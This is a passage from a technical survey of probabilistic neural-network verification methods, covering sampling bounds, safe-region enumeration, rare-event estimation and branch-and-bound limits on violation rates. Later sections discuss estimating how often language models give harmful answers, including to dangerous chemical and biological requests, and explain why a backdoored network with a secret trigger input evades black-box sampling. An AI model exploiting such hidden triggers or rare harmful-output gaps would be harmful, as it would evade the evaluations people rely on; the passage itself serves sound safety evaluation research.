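For example, suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1 and violates its specification whenever the input is below 0.3, so the true violation rate is 30%. The median of the violations is 0.15, but the median estimated from a sample might be 0.14. If the run cuts there and keeps the left part, the violations in that part fill 14% of the original box, which is doubled to give an estimate of 28%. If it keeps the right part, they fill 16% and the estimate is 32%. The two estimates average 30%. A cut at 0.5 would give 60% or 0%, which also average 30% but are much less useful.

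### Why the lower limit is valid

Without the discount, the average estimate is correct wherever the cuts are made. A run reaches a given final piece after s cuts with probability 1/2ˢ and multiplies the violations in that piece by 2ˢ, so each piece contributes exactly its own number of violations to the average. With the discount, the average estimate is 2^(−β) times the true rate.

Markov's inequality limits how often an estimate can be too high. A quantity that is never negative has at most a 1/k chance of exceeding k times its average. An estimate above the true rate is more than 2^β times the average estimate, so the chance of overestimating is at most 2^(−β). With β = 0.02, this bound is 98.6%, so it guarantees almost nothing about a single run.

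CountingProVe therefore performs t independent runs and returns the smallest estimate. That estimate is too high only if every run's estimate is too high, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350, so the lower limit is too high with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Gomes and colleagues chose their parameters to give the same bound of 2⁻⁷.

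CountingProVe gets an upper limit on the share of unsafe inputs by subtracting a lower limit on the share of safe inputs from 100%. Marzari and colleagues report the same 99% confidence for the resulting interval as for each limit alone, which is slightly too high. Each limit can fail with a probability of 0.8%, so the guarantee for both together is about 98.4%. Using 383 runs instead of 350 would restore the 99%.

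The guarantee doesn't cover how tight the limits are. In the example, a cut at 0.5 would almost certainly give a lower limit of 0%, which is correct but useless. A program that always returned "between 0% and 100%" would satisfy the guarantee too. Marzari and colleagues show that CountingProVe can run in polynomial time under some conditions on its time limits and cuts. This doesn't contradict the hardness results for counting, because the guarantee allows loose limits.

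### How wide the intervals are

All the networks in the table except the last have two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs.

| Inputs | Exact violation rate | Time for exact count | CountingProVe interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.70% to 22.60% | 42 min |
| 2 | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13% to 57.50% | 34 min |
| 2 | 68.05% | 210 min | 66.21% to 69.10% | 45 min |
| 5 | unknown | over 24 hours | 8.42% to 13.20% | 122 min |
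| 5 | unknown | over 24 hours | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 min |
| 5 | unknown | over 24 hours | 91.73% to 96.23% | 121 min |
| 10 | unknown | over 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
| 5 (ACAS Xu network 2.7, property φ2) | unknown | over 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

The intervals contain all three known rates. Marzari and colleagues also measured φ2 on 33 other ACAS Xu networks. Computing each interval took about four hours, and the average width was 2.83 percentage points. The runs are independent, so different processors could do them in parallel.

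The same verifier failed to count the third five-input network in 24 hours but needed only about three hours when CountingProVe used it on the small final pieces, so the improvement doesn't come from a faster verifier.

The interval's width depends heavily on β. For the network with a rate of 55.22%, Marzari and colleagues also tried β = 1.5 with only 5 runs, which gives a similar confidence. This took 32 seconds but produced an interval of 19.39% to 84.35%. The discount explains nearly all of this width, since 2^(−1.5) is about 0.35 and even perfect cuts would give a lower limit of only 19.5%. Sampling more violations also narrows the interval by improving the cuts. With β = 0.02, raising the number of sampled violations from 500,000 to 5 million reduced the width from 13.8 points to 2.2.

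The discount makes CountingProVe a poor tool for showing that violations are rare. With β = 0.02, it lowers the safe share of a network with no violations from 100% to 98.6%, so the upper limit on the violation rate is about 1.4% even if every cut is perfect. Marzari and colleagues tested five ACAS Xu networks on φ3, a property that all five satisfy, and got upper limits between 2.26% and 2.88%. For another network, a standard verifier took 74 seconds to prove that φ2 always holds, while CountingProVe took four hours to place the violation rate between 0% and 2.54%.

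Reducing the discount from 1.4% to 0.1% at the same confidence would require about 4,850 runs of CountingProVe, which would take more than two days per network at the speed above.

*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar experience with neural policies. CountingProVe balanced accuracy and speed well, especially when the unsafe region was large. Whenever it returned a rate below 1%, the researchers repeated the analysis with an exact method.

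### Finding safe boxes by sampling

A violation rate doesn't show where the violations are. A developer who knows that can retrain the network on those inputs or let a backup controller take over there. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, present a tool for this called ε-ProVe, which divides the inputs into safe and unsafe boxes. (Here ε is the smallest side length that a box can have.)

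The tool adds an output to the network that is at least 0 when the specification holds and negative when it doesn't. It then draws n random inputs from a box and records the smallest and largest values of this output. If the smallest is at least 0, it labels the box safe. If the largest is negative, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each part, until the boxes reach the minimum size.

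Sampling underestimates the range of outputs, so a box marked safe may contain violations that the sample missed, whereas ordinary bound propagation overestimates the range and never marks an unsafe box as safe. Taking more samples makes it less likely that a large share of violations is missed. If more than a fraction 1 − R of a box violates the specification, each random input has a chance below R of being safe, and the chance that all n are safe is below Rⁿ. With R = 99.5%, 1,379 samples bring this bound below 0.1%.

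To get an overall confidence of α for m boxes, ε-ProVe needs

n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m)).

For α = 99.9% and m = 10,000, this gives 3,216 samples per box, and the experiments use 3,500. Strictly, m should include every box that ε-ProVe tests, not only those it returns, because each test could mislabel a bad box. But doubling m adds only about 138 samples, so this makes little difference.

The method has two guarantees, which hold jointly with probability α. The safety guarantee is that at most a fraction 1 − R of each safe box violates the specification. For example, if the safe boxes cover 97.47% of the inputs and R = 99.5%, at least 96.98% of the inputs are safe, so the violation rate is at most 3.02%.

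The coverage guarantee assumes that the safe inputs form boxes whose sides are all at least kε long. The safe boxes that ε-ProVe returns then contain at least a share ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of all safe inputs, where d is the number of input variables. The returned boxes lie on a grid with spacing ε, so a side that is k cells long may lose part of a cell at each end, which leaves at least k − 2 whole cells. With k = 10, the guaranteed share is 64% for two inputs but only 33% for five. Raising k to 100 guarantees 90% for five inputs.

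This assumption rarely holds exactly for a ReLU network, because the border between safe and unsafe inputs is usually slanted and no finite set of boxes fits it. The theorem also requires R > 1 − εᵈ, so the smallest box must fill more than 1 − R of the input space. The experiments allow up to 18 cuts. If each cut halves a box, the smallest box fills 1/262,144 of the input space, and R would have to be above 99.9996%. The experiments use R = 99.5%, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the results below.

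### How much of the safe region ε-ProVe finds

The reference value in the table is an exact count for the two-input network. For the other networks, it comes from running a million random inputs, which took about half a second.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share of inputs in them | Reference safe share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 0.3 s |
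| Robot navigation policy | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% | 75.5 s |
| ACAS Xu network 2.1, φ2 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |
| ACAS Xu network 2.7, φ2 | 5 | 2,165 | 95.69% | 97.35% | 23.6 s |

Across all the networks tested, ε-ProVe underestimated the safe share by an average of 1.27%. This error is small relative to the safe share but large relative to the violation rate. For network 2.1, the reference violation rate is 0.75%, while ε-ProVe's upper limit is 3.02%, four times as high. That is still lower than the upper limit of 5.01% that CountingProVe gave for this network after four hours on a different computer.

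The reference values also allow a check on CountingProVe. The two sets of φ2 experiments share 33 networks, and all 33 reference rates fall within CountingProVe's intervals, in the lower half. For network 2.7, for instance, the reference rate is 2.65% and the interval is 2.35% to 5.22%. We would expect this because the discount takes 1.4% off a small number for the lower limit and 1.4% off a large one for the upper limit, so it moves the upper limit more.

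To test the safety guarantee, Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 safe boxes that ε-ProVe had found for one two-input network. The counter found no violations in 250 of them and violation rates of 0.03% and 0.05% in the other two, below the permitted 0.5%.

For networks with no violations, ε-ProVe returned the whole input space as a single safe box in under a second. A verifier confirmed two of these results. Without such a check, "100% safe" means only that the safe share is probably at least 99.5%. If a network violated its specification on one input in 10,000, ε-ProVe would still have a 70% chance of drawing only safe inputs in its 3,500 samples and returning the same answer.

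### Fewer boxes with random forests

Thousands of small boxes are hard to interpret and can use up a computer's memory. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RF-ProVe, a method meant to cover the preimage of an output (the set of inputs that produce it) with as few boxes as possible.

RF-ProVe trains a random forest on 20,000 random inputs. The forest is a collection of decision trees that each divide the input space into boxes differently. RF-ProVe selects the boxes in which every training input produced the desired output. It then draws ln δ / ln R new inputs from each selected box and discards the box if any of them produces a different output. With δ = 0.001 and R = 99.5%, this again takes 1,379 inputs per box.

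The table compares three tools on two control tasks, a simulated moon landing and an aerospace benchmark. Coverage is the share of the preimage inside the boxes, and error is the share of the boxes outside the preimage. PREMAP uses guaranteed bounds, so its error is zero.

| Task and target coverage | Tool | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, 75% | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
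| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins Rejoin, 90% | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Without the new samples, the error on Dubins Rejoin rose from 0.3% to 3.4%, because many boxes that looked pure contained only a few training inputs.

RF-ProVe's formal guarantee is weaker than its stated confidence of 99.9%. Unlike ε-ProVe's formula, RF-ProVe's doesn't correct for the number of boxes, so the 99.9% applies to each box separately, and the guaranteed confidence for 136 boxes together is at most about 86%. RF-ProVe also accepts a box without drawing new samples if enough training inputs already lie inside it. Those inputs aren't a fair test, because RF-ProVe fitted the box's borders to them. The measured errors were still all below the permitted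 0.5%.

The boxes can overlap, so their volumes can't just be added to get a rate. RF-ProVe estimates its coverage by drawing more random inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) groups CountingProVe, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe among methods for finding where a policy fails, and lists the probability of rare failures over long periods as an open problem.

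### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy chooses each action based on its current observation and its memory, called the hidden state. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents RNN-ProVe, which measures how often such a policy violates a specification in a given situation. RNN-ProVe uses random sampling instead of cutting the space into boxes.

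Most random hidden states could never arise in use, so RNN-ProVe trains a classifier on hidden states recorded during the policy's training and uses it to discard samples that look impossible. For a navigation task on a 4 × 4 grid, sampling without the classifier gave a violation rate of 23.87%. With the classifier, the rate was 1.42%, close to the 1.44% from an exact method. RNN-ProVe took 0.03 seconds, and the exact method took 223 seconds.

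The guarantee is additive, and in this example it allows an error of up to one percentage point at 99% confidence. It depends on the classifier being as accurate on random hidden states as on the recorded ones used to test it. The paper acknowledges that RNN-ProVe would need a very large number of samples for very rare violations.

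## When is random sampling enough, and when does it fail?

Random sampling, the method behind RNN-ProVe, works for any network and any input distribution we can draw from. The number of draws needed depends on the guarantee we want.

### Draws for an additive guarantee

If n draws are independent, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured share differs from the true rate by more than η with probability at most 2e^(−2nη²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

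n = ln(2/δ) / (2η²).

For an error of one percentage point at 99% confidence (η = δ = 0.01), the number of draws n is about 26,500. An ACAS Xu network and an image classifier with millions of weights need the same number of draws, and only the time per draw differs. Raising the confidence to 99.99% takes fewer than 50,000 draws, but halving η quadruples n.

Hoeffding's formula allows for the worst case, a true rate near 50%. After sampling, the Clopper–Pearson method usually gives a tighter interval, because the interval's width depends on the observed count. Its upper limit is the violation rate at which the probability of a count this low or lower is δ/2, and its lower limit is the rate at which the probability of a count this high or higher is δ/2. If 265 of 26,500 draws are violations, the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.85% to 1.17%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives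 0% to 2%.

If none of n random draws is a violation, the reasoning behind ε-ProVe's safe boxes shows that the violation rate is at most about ln(1/δ)/n, with confidence 1 − δ. This limit is 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%, so after 26,500 draws without a violation, the rate is below 0.018% at 99% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, also at 99% confidence, takes 4.6 million draws without a violation, and no number of draws can show that it is zero.

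These formulas require us to choose n in advance. If we keep drawing samples until the interval looks good enough, the stated confidence no longer applies.

### Draws for a model counter's guarantee

Random sampling can match a model counter's multiplicative guarantee, but it needs more samples when the true violation rate p is smaller. Chernoff bounds limit the error relative to p. Under one of these bounds, the rate measured from n samples is below (1 − a) × p with probability at most e^(−a²np/2).

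NPAQ's settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, allow an estimate as low as p/1.8, which is a fraction a = 4/9 below p. If we allow half of δ, a 0.1 chance, for estimates below that limit, setting e^(−a²np/2) = 0.1 gives n ≈ 23/p. With 23/p draws, the chance of an estimate more than 1.8 times too high is below 1%. The times in the table assume 2 million draws per second, roughly the speed at which Marzari and colleagues ran small networks to get their reference values.

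| Violation rate | Draws needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 233 | under a millisecond |
| 0.1% | 23,300 | 0.01 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 23 million | 12 seconds |
| 10⁻⁹ | 23 billion | 3 hours |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 135 days |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10¹⁷ years |

The constant of 23 is larger than necessary. An exact calculation shows that, when violations are rare, it is enough to sample until six violations have appeared, which takes about 6/p draws. The number of draws must still scale with 1/p, because with fewer than 1.6/p draws, the chance of seeing no violations is more than 20%, which exceeds δ.

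The formula also requires knowing p, which is what we want to measure. Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross solved this problem with a stopping rule, which fixes the number of violations in advance instead of the number of draws. We keep drawing until the count of violations reaches

1 + (1 + a) × 4(e − 2) ln(2/δ) / a²

and then divide this target by the number of draws. For a = 4/9 and δ = 0.2, the target is 49.4, so we stop at the fiftieth violation. If that takes 5 million draws, the estimate is 49.4 / 5,000,000, or about one in 100,000. The rule needs about 50/p draws on average, so not knowing the rate in advance only about doubles the work. Up to a constant factor, no method that relies on independent draws alone can do better.

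If a network has no violations, the rule never stops. In practice we cap the number of draws and, if we reach the cap without a violation, report the upper limit of 4.6/n.

### PROVERO: testing a threshold

Sometimes it is enough to know whether the violation rate is below a limit, such as one in a safety standard. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that tests this by sampling. The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO answers "yes" if the true rate is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η. If the rate is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

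PROVERO needs only black-box access, so it runs the network without examining its weights. It needs fewer samples to determine whether the violation rate is above or below a threshold when the two are far apart. If the rate is 30% and the threshold is 10%, a few hundred samples are enough.

Its basic test takes two rates, θ₁ and θ₂, and distinguishes "at most θ₁" from "above θ₂". It draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

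inputs and compares the share of violations with a cut-off between the two rates. To distinguish 15% from 25% at 99% confidence, for example, it needs about 875 draws and uses a cut-off of 19.9%. The wider the gap, the fewer draws it needs.

PROVERO starts with the widest gaps, testing 0 against θ and then θ + η against 1. A "yes" on the first test or a "no" on the second settles the question. Otherwise, it halves both gaps by moving their outer ends towards the threshold, and tests again. When the gaps have shrunk to η, it makes a final test of θ against θ + η. It divides δ among all the tests it might make, so that the total chance of a wrong answer is at most δ.

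In the main example for PROVERO, θ is 10%, η is 0.1% and δ is 1%. Estimating the rate directly would take over 55 million draws, or more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for one large image classifier. If the true rate is 30%, PROVERO needs 4,246 draws. Part of the difference arises because the 55 million figure comes from a loose bound. Hoeffding's inequality would require 9.2 million draws for the same decision. The rest arises because 30% is far from 10%. If the true rate were 10.05%, PROVERO would save little or nothing.

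The experiments covered 33 networks that classify handwritten digits and five that classify ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet networks had 15 to 50 million hidden units. For each test image, PROVERO checked whether the share of misclassified images within a given distance of it was below a threshold between 0.01% and 1%. It gave a conclusive answer in more than 95% of cases, with a time limit of 10 minutes per digit and about 33 minutes per photograph. ERAN, then one of the most scalable standard verifiers, timed out on all the ImageNet networks. On the digit networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the images once each pixel could change by more than 5% of its range.

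For the digit networks, PROVERO used 687 times fewer draws than direct estimation at a threshold of 0.01% and a margin of 0.1%. The saving comes mainly from a bound that is much tighter when rates are small, and the adaptive search contributes little. The median run took 83,121 draws, which is about the total for all the tests in the sequence combined, so most runs seem to have reached the final test. By the formula above, running only the final test would have taken about 19,000 draws.

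The proof also has a gap. The Chernoff bound for overestimates, as printed, is valid only if the error is no larger than the rate, and the tests with wide gaps break this condition. With θ = η = 0.1%, a setting used for the ImageNet networks, the earliest test draws about 16 inputs and returns "no" if even one is a violation. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the test wrongly returns "no" with a probability of about 1.6%, more than the permitted 1%. A correct bound would fix this by requiring a few more draws in the early tests.

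PROVERO can also compare networks. Baluta, Chua and colleagues searched for the largest distance at which it certified that at most about 0.1% of nearby images were misclassified. Across networks, this distance had an average correlation of about 0.85 with the smallest change that two standard attacks needed to fool the network. But an attacker needs only one misclassified image, so a low rate doesn't rule out a successful attack.

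Unlike NPAQ, PROVERO does not estimate the violation rate or provide a multiplicative guarantee. It returns yes or no for a single threshold, and a "yes" at θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1% shows only that the rate is at most 0.11%. But PROVERO handles ordinary networks of any size, while NPAQ handles binarized ones with about 50,000 parameters. PROVERO also works with any input distribution we can sample from and with networks that make random choices.

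### Importance sampling

When violations are very rare, we can use importance sampling, which draws more inputs from the regions where we expect violations and weights the results to correct for this. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, each violation counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average is still an unbiased estimate of the violation rate, provided that q gives every possible violation some chance of being drawn.

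Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1 and violates its specification when the input is below 0.000001, so the true rate is one in a million. We draw half of our samples from the whole range and half from inputs below 0.00001. About 5% of all samples are violations, each with a weight of about 0.00002, so the estimate is 5% × 0.00002, or one in a million. A few hundred samples are enough, whereas plain sampling needs millions.

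Sampling can fail when there is a violating region we don't know about. Suppose the network also fails between 0.7 and 0.70001, so the true rate is 11 in a million. Each draw has only a 1 in 200,000 chance of landing there, so 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss it. We would then get a steady estimate of one in a million, with no sign in the data that it is 11 times too low. The estimate is still correct on average, because it is far too high in the rare cases where a draw does land there.

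### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't require us to guess where the violations are. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied it to neural networks, using a score that measures how close an input comes to a violation. For the ACAS Xu property φ2, the score could be how far "clear of conflict" is above the highest-scoring of the other advisories, so that an input is a violation when its score is at least 0. With the settings they used most, the algorithm works as follows:

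1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Keep the 1,000 inputs with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the current level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until at least 10% of the inputs are violations.

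The estimate is the product of 0.1 for each completed round and the final share of violations. If 30% of the inputs are violations after six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. The method estimates the probabilities of several common events instead of one very rare one, and it also produces examples of violations.

If a network has no violations, the algorithm would run forever, finding inputs that come closer and closer to a violation without reaching one. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero.

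One experiment compared multilevel splitting with plain random sampling on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A standard verifier had shown that 172 of the properties had violations and 328 did not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling, with 10 billion draws per property, missed the violations in the 8 properties where they were rarest. Sampling took about 3 minutes per property, while splitting took about 3 seconds. Where both methods found violations, their estimates of how often they occur agreed closely.

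This comparison favours splitting too much when violations are common, because plain sampling then needs far fewer than 10 billion draws. Each round of splitting runs the network 10 million times. At a violation rate of one in a million, splitting needs about 50 million runs in total, while plain sampling needs 23 million to estimate the rate within a factor of 1.8. At a rate of one in a trillion, splitting needs about 110 million runs and plain sampling needs 23 trillion.

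The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate. Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier as they trained it to be robust to small changes in the image. They set the minimum at e^(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and for many of the test images the estimate fell below it. This doesn't rule out violations, because the neighbourhood of a 784-pixel digit image can contain more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ other images, and a share of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ would still be an enormous number of them.

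These probabilities come without an (ε, δ) guarantee. The estimate is correct on average only if the inputs in each round are a perfect random sample of all inputs above the current level, and if the score varies continuously. After a finite number of steps, the sample is only approximate, and nobody can say in general how many steps are enough. The estimates changed little when Webb and colleagues repeated the procedure or took more steps, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate.

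The score can also steer the search away from violations. Suppose most violations lie in a small pocket surrounded by inputs with low scores. The early rounds then discard everything near the pocket, and small steps can't cross the low-scoring inputs to reach it. Repeated runs could give similar estimates that are all far too low.

### Rare outputs of language models

The same problem arises for language models, which companies run so often that even very rare failures will occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a case that fits the definition of a violation rate. The inputs are random strings of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes), and a violation is an input for which the model assigns the highest next-token probability to a particular target token.

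"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested methods on small models with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions, such as random Python tokens or Spanish words. For each model and distribution, it used 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to measure how often the model output each token, then selected 256 target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

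Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One used gradients to identify tokens that make the target more likely and drew them more often, treating each input position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could also account for combinations of tokens. The first did better on the smallest model and the second on the larger ones.

A third method records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs instead of searching for violations. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,536 recorded activations, this would give about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. It did better than plain sampling but worse than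 importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton still argue for methods of this kind, because importance sampling fails whenever violations are hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends the idea to simple layered networks with random weights, but trained networks have structure that random ones lack.

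*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that, on the same test, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens and the recombination method overestimated their rates. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known true rates, which a real user wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the inputs. Their estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but the errors varied more from token to token.

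The method has no formal guarantee, and Parulekar and Liu say it isn't suitable for certifying safety. It draws activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text. Such estimates are also hard to check by random sampling. At a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion random inputs produce only about four violations, so the rate measured from them has a standard error of nearly 50% of its value.

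A different approach is to extrapolate from common failures to rare ones. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so each query has its own probability of producing a bad output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for a sample of queries and forecasts the highest probability in a much larger set.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. If p is the probability for the worst query in a set, the theory suggests that −log p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the set becomes ten times as large. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so that −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability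 of about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in their sample.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. For most of these tests, they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

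The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the trend continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the trend over at most three orders of magnitude, and extrapolating to billions of queries would go much further. People trying to misuse a model will also change their queries when the first ones fail.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single query. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, samples from the altered model and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. It matched plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

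Their results show how misleading it can be to test only one answer per query. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. They also report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But they compared these estimates with reference values from 10,000 plain samples, which would contain only one harmful answer on average at that rate, so the comparison can't show how accurate such small estimates are.

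In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also applied multilevel splitting to leading commercial models, testing GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alongside ten open-weight models. They looked for prompts that make a model write far too much and, on the open-weight models only, for prompts that make it repeat itself. Splitting requires small steps, which are hard to define for text, so they take the steps in a space of ordinary numbers and convert each point into a prompt using the vocabulary of a separate, smaller model.

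Eshra and colleagues could estimate the probability of severe cases with as few as 200 runs. However, this probability applies to their artificial distribution of prompts, and it changes considerably when they build the prompts with a different smaller model. They say that it doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

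### The case against sampling

In the NPAQ paper, Baluta and colleagues reject sampling, arguing that a fast multiplicative estimate for every network would imply NP = RP. A stronger argument, which doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, applies to methods that only run the network.

Imagine two networks with 100 binary inputs. One is always safe. The other is identical except that it fails on a single secret input, like a backdoor with a 100-bit password. Anyone who can only run the networks has to try that exact input to tell them apart, and a billion attempts have a chance of about one in 10²¹ of including it. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting don't help, because nothing in the outputs hints at where the secret input is. A SAT solver works on the weights themselves, so it has a chance of finding it. (The solver can fail as well. If the network compares a cryptographic hash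 of its input with a stored value, finding the password means breaking the hash.)

This argument applies only to very low rates. With a budget of B runs, plain sampling gives the same guarantee as NPAQ for every rate above 23/B, which is about 2 in a billion for the 10 billion runs that Webb and colleagues used. The lowest of the NPAQ results described earlier, a trojan success rate of 0.19%, is far above that threshold. In terms of complexity theory, the argument applies to rates that shrink faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the network's size, such as 2⁻ⁿ for n inputs. It doesn't apply to a fixed rate, such as 1% or one in a million, however large the network is.

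Baluta and colleagues also point out that checking whether two networks have similar output distributions can take about √(2ⁿ) samples for n inputs, or about 10¹⁵ when n is 100. This is harder than measuring a violation rate because it involves comparing probabilities across a huge number of possible outputs, while a violation rate depends on a single yes-or-no result for each input. For example, we can measure how often two networks disagree by giving both the same random inputs and counting how often their outputs differ.

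Violation rates below a few in a billion can still matter, because a system that handles billions of inputs a day will encounter such violations by chance. An adversary doesn't choose inputs at random, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest violation may then matter more than the rate.

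## Can a verifier bound the violation rate with certainty, and how do the methods compare on the same network?

Random sampling gives an interval that is only probably right, and ε-ProVe relies on sampled inputs to label a box safe. Bound propagation can replace the samples because it computes bounds that contain every output for a box of inputs. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents PV, a branch-and-bound tool that uses bound propagation to compute lower and upper limits on the violation rate.

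### Adding up settled boxes

PV keeps a list of unsettled boxes, which at first contains only the whole input space. The limits start at 0% and 100%. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick the unsettled boxes with the highest probability, many at a time.
2. Use bound propagation to find out whether all, none or possibly some of the inputs in each box violate the specification.
3. If all of them do, add the box's probability to the lower limit. If none do, subtract it from the upper limit.
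4. Cut each remaining box in two and put both halves back on the list.

The one-ReLU network from earlier, y = ReLU(x1 − x2), has both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. If y must be at most 0.4, the true violation rate is 18%. In the box where x1 is at least 0.75 and x2 is at most 0.25, x1 − x2 is at least 0.5, so y is also at least 0.5 and the whole box violates the specification. The table shows the limits on the violation rate when all boxes are squares of the same size.

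| Side of each box | All violations | No violations | Undecided | Limits on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 6.3% to 37.5% |
| 1/8 | 6 | 49 | 9 | 9.4% to 23.4% |
| 1/16 | 36 | 201 | 19 | 14.1% to 21.5% |

The undecided boxes are the ones that the border between safe and unsafe inputs runs through. PV reaches the same limits with fewer boxes because it stops splitting a box once it has decided whether the box is safe or unsafe.

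In a larger network, bound propagation also fails to decide some boxes that don't touch the border. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, treats all intermediate values as independent. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0. PV uses a tighter method called CROWN, which expresses the limits as linear functions of the inputs so that such terms can cancel. These limits are still somewhat loose, but they tighten as the boxes get smaller.

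Boetius and colleagues prove that the limits converge to the true rate if inputs exactly on the border have zero probability. Their proof requires PV to keep cutting every side of a box, for example by regularly choosing the longest one. In the experiments they used a different rule, which picks the cut it estimates will help bound propagation most. This rule performed best, but the convergence proof doesn't cover it. The limits are valid with either rule, but the implementation doesn't account for floating-point rounding, so they are strictly guaranteed only in exact arithmetic.

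PV can also verify statements that combine several probabilities. Suppose a fairness rule requires the approval rate of one group to be at least 80% of another's. If the limits are 30% to 34% for the first group and 40% to 44% for the second, the ratio is between 0.68 and 0.85, so PV can't yet tell whether the network follows the rule. After further cutting, the limits might be 31% to 32% and 41% to 42%. The ratio is then at most about 0.78, which proves that the network breaks the rule.

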